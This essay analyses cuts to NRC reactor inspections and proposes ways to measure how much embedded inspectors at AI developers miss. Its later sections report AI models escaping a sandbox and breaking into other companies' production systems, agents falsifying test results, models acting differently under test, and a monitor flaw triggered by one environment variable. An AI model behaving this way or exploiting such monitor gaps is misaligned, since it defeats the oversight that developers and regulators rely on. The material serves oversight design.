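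Inspections of how licensees identify and resolve problems produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other procedure, but the staff still proposed to drop the routine team visit. Only 12 of the findings were White, and none of those came from the team. That is a reasonable argument for dropping the visit, but 12 is a small number. If teams produced a fifth of White findings in the long run, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 12 came from them.

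In Hunter's report, among precursors linked to inspection findings, the deficiencies that added most to the risk usually involved inadequate procedures or ineffective corrective action programmes. This is a reason for caution here, because these teams examine corrective action programmes.

### The value of inspections that find little

In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) voted for the cut but criticized the yield measure, arguing that engineering inspections should not be judged only by the significance of their findings. Most of those findings are Green because engineers are checking how close equipment is to failing before it fails. The benefit comes later, when an accident begins and a standby system has to work.

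If an engineering inspection team finds a hidden error in the calculation of a standby pump's flow, and the licensee corrects it, the record will probably contain one Green finding or none. The record would look just as good if the team had missed the error, until the plant needed the pump.

Marzano supported the staff's plan for a yearly engineering inspection and wanted to see the results of a two-year review before any change to that schedule. The Commission switched to a three-year interval immediately. Previously, each site had a large or small engineering inspection every year, averaging 280 hours. The new average is about 58 hours a year, a cut of 79%. These inspections look for the defects that are least likely to show up in the NRC's safety trends.

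The effect could take decades to develop. Suppose a site introduces one design error a year, an engineering team finds 10% of existing errors on each visit, and nobody else finds any. With yearly visits, the number of errors present before each inspection levels off at 10. If the visits then changed to every three years, there would be 12 errors before the next one and eventually 30. Licensees also find their own errors, so the true increase should be smaller, but little of it would appear in the first few years.

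The staff had considered the combined effect of fewer inspections and fewer recorded findings. In the NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, they relied on four safeguards: yearly engineering inspections, continued attention to how licensees handle problems, a full complement of resident inspectors, and keeping every inspection area. The Commission then removed the yearly engineering inspections, but it strengthened the attention to how licensees handle problems by keeping the team visit.

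The NRC can keep every inspection area in the programme and still check less within each one. For fire protection, the yearly minimum fell from 16 samples to 12. At a site with 60 plant areas to check in turn, an inspector doing the minimum would take five years to check them all, instead of just under four.

Resident inspectors are a stronger safeguard. King kept at least two at each site and proposed giving them some of the specialists' work, since the resident inspectors' own procedures would take 232 fewer hours a year. Marzano worried that they would be overburdened and lack the necessary skills, and the Commission ordered training for them. Seven resident offices were already below 90% staffed in 2025, according to Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

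The staff themselves warned that without large teams and deep reviews of a plant's design, inspectors might miss some latent problems and be slower to recognise declining performance. Region III, the NRC's Midwest office, did not concur with King's paper. King also mentions a formal objection to the new screening criteria, but the NRC has not made the text of that objection public.

Outside critics have focused on how many changes the NRC is making at once. In a letter of 18 September 2026 published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur listed 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, and questioned whether the NRC had assessed their cumulative effect. They asked for baseline data, measures of success and the results that would lead the agency to restore a requirement. Without such measures, the NRC would find it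 hard to show that cutting inspection hours is safe, although the requests themselves are not evidence of danger.

### A new threshold in the same summer

The NRC raised the threshold for a more-than-minor problem on 18 May 2026, and at least some of the revised inspection procedures took effect on 1 July, including NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026). Green findings should now fall because of both the cut in hours and the higher threshold, and the number of findings alone can't show how much each contributed. If the cut in hours reduced findings by 20% and the new threshold reduced them by 40%, inspectors would record 48% as many as before, and they would record the same number if the two percentages were swapped.

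The staff had good reasons for changing the threshold. Under the old criteria, a harmless calculation error and an error that disabled the same equipment could both be rated Green. Inspectors also had to interpret undefined phrases such as "adversely affects a cornerstone objective". Findings under the new criteria should be more meaningful and vary less between regions, but their number isn't directly comparable with those of earlier years.

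A new list in inspection reports may preserve some of the lost information. Inspectors can use it to record noteworthy entries that an inspection prompted a licensee to make in its corrective action system, even if the inspection produced no finding. Marzano wanted these entries published so that later inspectors could check the repairs. But under the NRC's manual, inspectors "may" list the documents for minor violations, so the length of the list will depend partly on each inspector's habits.

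The criteria for more serious findings, those above Green, have changed too. The May changes did not alter them, as Morgan Lewis explains, but in August a change notice from the NRC (2026) removed two grounds for a greater-than-Green finding on radiation safety, including a "substantial potential for overexposure". A future fall in these findings could therefore partly reflect the new rules. The performance indicators have a different weakness, because King's plan replaced the separate procedure for verifying them with checks during other inspections, which gives inspectors more discretion over what to verify.

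The changes should affect precursor counts less. In 2023 a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, and the NRC eventually found only a minor violation by the licensee, which it couldn't directly link to the failure. Hunter's programme did its own calculation and counted a precursor for each of the two reactors. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were associated with greater-than-Green findings, but licensees had filed event reports on nine of the ten, so the analysts would probably have learned of most of them without an inspection finding.

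The NRC could still make its counts of Green findings from before and after the change in criteria comparable. Two groups of staff could screen the same few hundred issues, one using the old criteria and the other the new, without seeing each other's decisions. If 200 issues counted as findings under the old criteria and 120 under the new, researchers could multiply earlier totals by about 0.6. They would need a separate factor for each type of inspection, because the new criteria probably exclude a larger share of engineering findings than of other findings.

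### What the required reviews could detect

The Commission ordered a review of the new engineering inspection 24 months after it begins, or around mid-2028. Because sites are inspected every three years, only about two-thirds would have had the new inspection by then. The Commission also suspended a planned review of the previous engineering programme, which could have provided a baseline.

A broader self-assessment is due in December 2028. The Commission also wants an assessment of all the reforms together within 24 months of the final reactor rules under the executive order. Marzano had proposed another assessment in December 2029, after a full three-year cycle, but the order doesn't include that date. It allows the staff to readjust inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance" but doesn't define that phrase.

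A decline would have to be large for the NRC to recognise it by 2028. If events follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of *a* per year before the cut and *b* after it, the number of years of data needed on each side is approximately:

years = 7.85 × (a + b) / (b − a)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction if nothing has changed. Detecting a 30% rise from 10 precursors a year to 13 would take 7.85 × 23 / 9, or about 20 years of data before the change and 20 years after.

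The count for 2024 was ten. The average for the decade was only 7.4, and a lower average makes a rise harder to detect. King's chart of scrams has no yearly totals, but its scale ends at 120, so half the early average can't be more than about 60. The table uses 50 as a rough figure. Licensee event reports are much more common, and Hunter counted 165 in 2024.

| Measure | Yearly number | Years on each side to detect a 30% rise | Years on each side to detect a 10% rise |
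|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors, 2024 count | 10 | 20 | 165 |
| Precursors, 2015–2024 average | 7.4 | 27 | 223 |
| Scrams | about 50 | 4 | 33 |
| Licensee event reports | 165 | 1.2 | 10 |

These figures are optimistic because events aren't fully independent. One faulty part in a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania caused two of the ten precursors in 2024, one for each reactor.

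Ten years of data from before the cut leave the old average number of precursors so uncertain that the NRC could never reach an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise, however long it waited. Including the years before 2015 would make a new increase look smaller, because precursors were more common then. By December 2028, with about two and a half years of data since the cut, the yearly number would have to almost double for the NRC to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

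Data on scrams and event reports would be available sooner but would be less useful. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 involved equipment, mostly standby diesel generators, that was degraded for between three months and a year. Such faults seldom cause a scram, and with fewer inspections, fewer of them could be found and reported.

The NRC doesn't have to wait for conventional statistical significance to act. At the old average, it would expect about 18 or 19 precursors in two and a half years. It could decide now to restore some hours if the total reached 25. That would happen about 9% of the time if the underlying rate hadn't changed, and about 72% of the time if the rate had risen by half. Whether this rule is worthwhile depends on how the burden of unnecessary inspections compares with the harm of overlooking a real decline in safety.

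### Would a staggered introduction have taught more?

The NRC could have cut inspection hours at a randomly chosen half of its 54 or so sites in July 2026 and at the rest a year or two later. Comparing the two groups would then have cancelled out industry-wide changes, as in the studies of reactor sales. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate those changes from the effect of the cut. Its baseline is also unclear, because inspectors had already switched from a typical number of samples to the minimum in July 2025, and a government shutdown later that year disrupted inspections.

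Even if the NRC had staggered the cut in inspection hours, precursors would have been too rare to be a useful measure. Detecting a 30% difference between two halves of the industry would take about 54 years using precursors and eight using scrams. Staggering would mainly have helped with measures closer to inspection itself, such as Green findings. If each half normally produced 150 Green findings a year, delaying the cut for one half by a single year could have revealed a difference of about 30%. With the new threshold in force at every plant, that difference would have come from the cut in hours alone.

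Staggering the cut would have meant a year or two of extra inspection at some sites, and it would have been somewhat awkward for regional specialists working under two sets of procedures. These drawbacks seem modest for a change that the NRC expects to last, although the staff would also have had to explain to some licensees why other plants got relief first.

The new schedule still allows a smaller test. Engineering teams will visit roughly a third of sites each year, and the NRC could draw the order by lottery within each region. Researchers could then compare recently inspected sites with those still waiting, looking at how many old design errors the licensees found themselves and how long each error had existed. If licensees at recently inspected sites found more of their own errors, the visits would have a benefit beyond the inspectors' own findings.

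## Judging government inspectors stationed at AI developers

No government appears to station inspectors at an AI developer as the NRC does at reactors. Private evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI since March 2026, and researchers and legislators have proposed government programmes. None of these efforts has a record long enough to analyse. A government that started a programme now could plan from the start to measure what its inspectors miss, which the NRC has hardly done in almost fifty years.

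### Who works inside AI developers now

Most outside evaluators test an AI model by sending it questions or tasks over the internet and studying its replies, usually shortly before the company releases it. This way, they learn little about how the company uses its models internally, including as AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that write code and run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

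In an embedded assessment, by contrast, outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, typically in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

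The chief executives of both companies then promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic gave it to METR's researchers in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls (Apollo Research, 2026, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

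In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Governments have less access than these private groups, and much of it depends on the companies' consent. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the US administration had no authority to make developers submit models for vetting. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,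 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, a power it has had since August 2026, but it doesn't let the Commission station an official at the company.

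California has come closest to the NRC's arrangement. In September it passed laws that set up a framework and a state registry for independent AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises a bill, AB 1, introduced on 7 December, under which the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. If the state chooses the evaluators, it avoids the weakness of the old audits in Gujarat, where firms could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

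Government employees can also come under pressure. Staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre were told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Proposals that cite the NRC, and those that prefer banking

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, makes the most direct use of the NRC as a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that companies obey such a halt. One is to keep full-time auditors inside the companies most able to break it, and Scher cites the NRC's resident inspectors as the precedent.

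The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* also begins with the resident inspectors, an image it calls "powerful but somewhat misleading", and proposes banking as a better model. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, with wide rights to demand information. The essay argues that supervisors need to watch one company continuously and know it well, but treats their presence in its offices as a practical detail. Bank supervisors can do almost all their work remotely, and the essay predicts that AI will be more like banking than nuclear power in this respect.

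Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear regulation as one of several precedents, but they want independent organisations to do the work and to refer serious problems to a government body if the company's own board fails to act. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds, and that the White House has reviewed a similar plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws instead on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It treats on-site inspection as a long-term goal because that agency took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model rules for inspections.

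The NRC is good evidence that a government can keep inspectors on site for decades, but much weaker evidence that they prevent accidents. A government that copied the NRC's reporting system would also have difficulty finding out whether its inspectors prevent them. Work on measuring this at AI developers has barely begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a federal plan that OpenAI published in June and concluded that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions the plan depends on did not yet exist.

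### What would count as a violation?

An NRC inspector can compare a half-closed valve with a written procedure, but few laws set such specific requirements for AI developers. California's main law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack was serious enough to require a report. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every fact of that case and still record different numbers of violations.

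Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that, before legislators have written detailed rules, evaluators can start by checking whether developers' own safety claims are true. If a company says its monitors cover every internal agent, an evaluator can look for one they don't cover.

This is practical, but it penalises ambitious promises. Suppose one developer claims to monitor at least 99% of its agents' actions and actually monitors 97%, while another claims 90% and monitors 92%. Only the first has broken its promise, even though it leaves 3% of actions unmonitored and the second leaves 8%. The signatories of the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. If each company writes its own standards, its number of violations will depend on how much it promised as well as how it behaved.

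Inspectors could avoid some of this trouble by recording weaknesses in safety controls, including those that break no rule. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the company's system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so monitors were much less likely to check it. This is the nearest AI equivalent of the half-closed valve on a standby pump, because nothing looks wrong in daily use and the flaw matters only when an agent does something the monitors should catch. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

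### Which incidents come to light by themselves

A break-in at another company is the closest thing to a self-revealing finding because the victim may notice, though that isn't certain. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during cybersecurity tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic had at first missed such incidents, and they mention a similar case at Meta. Other failures have no outside victim, such as when an agent falsifies a test result or weakens a safeguard on the company's own network.

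Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. As with the French plant managers, more disclosures could mean more incidents or more openness. AB 1 would make developers report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. If it passes, the number of reports will probably rise even if incidents don't become more common.

The number of incidents also depends on how much the agents work, as the number of scrams depends on how long a reactor runs, so a regulator would need to collect the agents' working hours as well as the number of incidents.

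As at a reactor, a low number of findings at an AI developer would prove little, because inspectors may have missed most of the problems or deterred the developer from causing them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the share of problems that inspectors find can depend on the model they are inspecting.

Restrictions on publication can reduce the count further. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose 20 problems exist and the evaluators find 12, four of which they know about only from conversations. If OpenAI attests to one of the four, the public learns of nine. Apollo may say when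 OpenAI has declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that the published list was incomplete.

### Two inspectors and the same logs

A programme could estimate its detection rate by having two inspectors check the same things independently and comparing what they find. The NRC could do this by re-inspecting equipment that a resident inspector had just checked. Suppose inspector A finds 40 problems and inspector B finds 30, including 15 that A also found.

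Inspector B found 15 of A's 40 problems, or 37.5%. If B is equally good at finding the problems that A missed, then B's 30 are also 37.5% of the total, so the total is 80. The general formula is:

total ≈ (A's problems × B's problems) / problems found by both = (40 × 30) / 15 = 80

Together the inspectors found 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different problems, so together they missed about 25. A found 15 of the 30 problems B found, so the same reasoning gives A a detection rate of 50%.

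Chance has a large effect on these figures. A standard approximation puts the total between about 65 and 109, so the number that both missed could be from 10 to 54. That range is still far more informative than a single inspector's list of 40, which is consistent with any total of 40 or more.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because they make the estimate too low. The two lists would look exactly the same if there were 25 obvious problems and 100 obscure ones:

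| Type of problem | Total | A finds | B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 25 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 15 | 3 | 68 |
| All | 125 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 70 |

The inspectors overlap mostly on the obvious problems, which makes them look more thorough than they are. They have missed 70 problems, not the 25 that their overall overlap suggests. If they can sort their findings by difficulty, for instance by separating problems visible in a log from those that require reading code, they can apply the formula to each group and get the correct totals of 25 obvious problems and 100 obscure ones. But the estimate for obscure problems then depends on only three that both inspectors found. It would have been 150 if they had both found two, and 75 if they had both found four.

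Mistakes in the procedure can make the estimate too high or too low. If the inspectors split the work, with A concentrating on monitoring and B on agents' permissions, they will find fewer of the same problems and the estimate will be too high. An overlap of six would imply 200 problems. If B hears what A has found, their findings will overlap more, and an overlap of 20 would imply only 60 problems. Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded reports describe the same problem.

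In one respect, AI developers are easier to inspect twice than reactors. At a plant, a second inspector has to arrive before anyone closes a valve that was wrongly left open. At an AI developer, both inspectors can work from identical copies of last month's agent logs and permission settings, so the company can fix urgent problems at once without spoiling the comparison.

AI agents could help inspect the large volume of logs, but a person and a model, or models from different developers, would make a better pair of inspectors than two copies of the same model. Two copies would probably overlook the same problems, so their findings would overlap heavily and the resulting estimate of missed problems would be too low.

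OpenAI's pilot could provide a small trial. Its four assessors mostly examine different subjects, so the number of problems each reports can't be used to compare how good they are. But Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour by models during training. If OpenAI gave them the same random sample of transcripts, and neither saw the other's notes until both had finished, the overlap in their findings would give a first estimate of how much each misses.

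### Planted defects

A programme can also hide defects deliberately and count how many the inspectors find. A few people at the developer would have to agree to this and know where every defect was, but the inspectors would not know the locations.

The planted defects must be harmless. Staff could disconnect one source of data from a copy of a monitoring system, leave excessive permissions on a dummy account that can't reach any real system, or add an invented transcript of an agent's forbidden action to a set of real ones. They should not weaken a working safeguard, because a real agent might exploit the gap.

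Suppose they plant 20 defects over several months and the inspectors find 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. If the inspectors also found 30 real problems in that time, the best estimate of the total number of real problems is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Using the ends of the detection-rate interval instead of 60% gives a range of about 37 to 83.

The interval is wide because the programme planted only 20 defects. If the inspectors had found 60 of 100, it would run from about 50% to 70%. Even finding all 20 would only show that the detection rate was probably above 83%. To have an 80% chance of telling an inspector who finds 60% of defects from one who finds 40%, the programme would have to plant about 97 for each.

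Real defects are probably harder to find than planted ones, because staff can only plant defects they have thought of. If inspectors found only 30% of real problems, half the rate for planted ones, their 30 findings would imply 100 real problems instead of 50. Staff could make planted defects more realistic by modelling them on old flaws that took people a long time to discover, and showing them only to inspectors who had never heard of the originals.

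Double inspection and planted defects therefore both tend to underestimate the total number of problems. If both methods gave an estimate of about 25 hidden problems, their agreement would be less reassuring than it looked, and it would be safer to treat 25 as a minimum.

Planting test cases can also show where a safeguard fails. Charnock and colleagues recommend checking whether a developer's monitors cover agents' important activity, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond correctly to the flags. If the monitors cover 90% of activity, flag 80% of the harmful actions they cover, and staff respond correctly to 75% of those flags, the system stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54% of harmful actions. Evaluators could plant test cases at each stage and see that staff review was the weakest. METR already does something close to this when it tries to get past a company's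 monitors, but these exercises don't measure how much METR itself misses.

Employees will sometimes find planted defects before the inspectors do. If they find five of the 20, the inspectors' detection rate should be based on the other 15, and the five are evidence of how well the company's own checks work.

### Designing a programme that can be measured

The NRC chooses what to inspect based on risk, so nobody can extrapolate from its samples to the rest of a plant. An AI inspector could avoid this problem by also checking a random sample. Suppose a developer has 200 deployments of internal agents. The inspector examines the 20 that look most worrying and finds excessive permissions in eight. The inspector then draws 20 of the other 180 at random and finds excessive permissions in two, or 10%. That suggests about 18 cases among the 180, and 26 in all. Extrapolating from the worrying group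 alone would have given 80. With only 20 random checks the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 57 cases among the 180, but more random checks over the year would narrow it.

A lottery can also help show whether inspection prevents problems. Each quarter, the programme could randomly select half of a company's agent projects for close inspection and give the rest ordinary checks. It could later examine both halves equally thoroughly and compare the results. The difference would probably understate the benefit of inspection, because engineers on the unselected projects would also take care if they thought their project might be selected next.

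Inspectors should rotate too, in an order that doesn't depend on which company seems to need attention. If five teams rotated among five developers every quarter, with one team at each developer at a time, each team could visit every developer once in 15 months. No team would then have a better record just because it was assigned the easiest companies. But teams that move every three months may never learn enough to find a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. A better compromise may be to keep a permanent team at each developer and have visitors from the other teams re-inspect a random sample of its work. The permanent team would learn the systems, and the visitors would bring a fresh perspective and produce the second list required for the overlap formula.

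The programme also needs a record of everything inspectors examined, including what they found in good order. The NRC mostly lacks such a record, and keeping one would be a lot of work for people who walk around a plant. At an AI developer, it could take almost no extra work. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging evaluators' activity to protect the company's secrets, and the same log would record which systems an inspector opened and for how long. If findings fell by half, an analyst could check whether inspectors had looked at half as much.

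The threshold for recording a problem should stay fixed, or at least change in a way that people can trace. The safest approach is to record every problem, however small, and rate its seriousness in a separate column. Anyone who later prefers a stricter threshold can then apply it to the old records. To check whether the ratings are drifting, every inspector could rate the same 50 written cases once a year. Since the cases stay the same, a drop from 20 rated serious one year to 15 the next would mean that the inspectors' standards had changed.

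The record should also include requests that the developer refuses. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give a reason whenever they deny access, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would bias the published record, because companies would be most likely to withdraw after the worst results. Announcing every assessment when it begins would at least let readers see which reports are missing.

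### Limits and objections

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* estimates that only three to six American companies work at the frontier. That makes close supervision affordable, but it rules out the kind of comparison that researchers made between hundreds of Californian firms. Serious incidents are also too rare to be a good measure of success. Charnock and colleagues list five break-ins in 2026, counting Anthropic's three separately. If an inspection programme cut the number from five a year to 2.5, a regulator would need about nine years of data both before and after the change to expect to recognise the improvement, according to the formula for precursors in the previous section. Detection rates can be measured much sooner, but a high rate shows only that inspectors find problems, not that finding them prevents disasters.

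Developers constantly fine-tune models and give them new tools and permissions, so a detection rate measured in March may be wrong by June. Planting 20 defects every quarter would show large changes. Combining four quarters would give a more precise figure, but only if the true rate stayed about the same all year. In that case, finding 48 of 80 defects would narrow the interval to about 48% to 71%. Nuclear plants change more slowly, but some of their defects stay hidden from inspectors for decades.

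**Secrecy.** Developers worry that evaluators will learn commercial secrets, and that a court could order disclosure of the records of the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A complete list of unrepaired weaknesses would also help an attacker. These are good reasons to keep the details confidential, but not the totals. The public could learn that two inspectors found 40 and 30 problems, with 15 in common, without learning what any of them were.

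Few organisations have people skilled enough to do this work, and re-inspection takes time they could spend looking somewhere new. Re-inspecting only a tenth of the work would limit the time lost. Inspectors might also start hunting for planted defects at the expense of real ones, so the planted defects should be varied, and few compared with the real problems inspectors usually find.

**Benefits that counts don't measure.** Charnock and colleagues regard deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of embedded assessments, but working on site also allows informal contact. Evaluators can ask a follow-up question in person, notice that a document doesn't match what they have seen, or hear a concern that an employee hasn't raised with management. They may also be able to start investigating an incident on the day it happens, because they already know the systems and have the legal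 agreements in place. Even without writing a finding, a bank supervisor who asks "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" may change the bank's next decision.

This is probably the best argument against judging inspectors by numbers alone. A regulator that paid or promoted them by their number of findings would discourage these conversations. Some of the benefit can still be measured. A programme could record how many problems it learned of through informal remarks, and how many hours passed between an incident and the inspectors' first look at the logs.

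Informal contact also has a drawback, because supervisors who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their views. The essay on continuous supervision calls this cultural capture and regards it as one of the problems that close supervision makes worse. Planted defects can partly test for it. An inspector who notices a planted defect but doesn't record it, having accepted a friendly assurance that it doesn't matter, is scored as having missed it. If a long-serving team's score fell while visiting inspectors' scores at the same company held steady, the regulator would have a reason to move the team.
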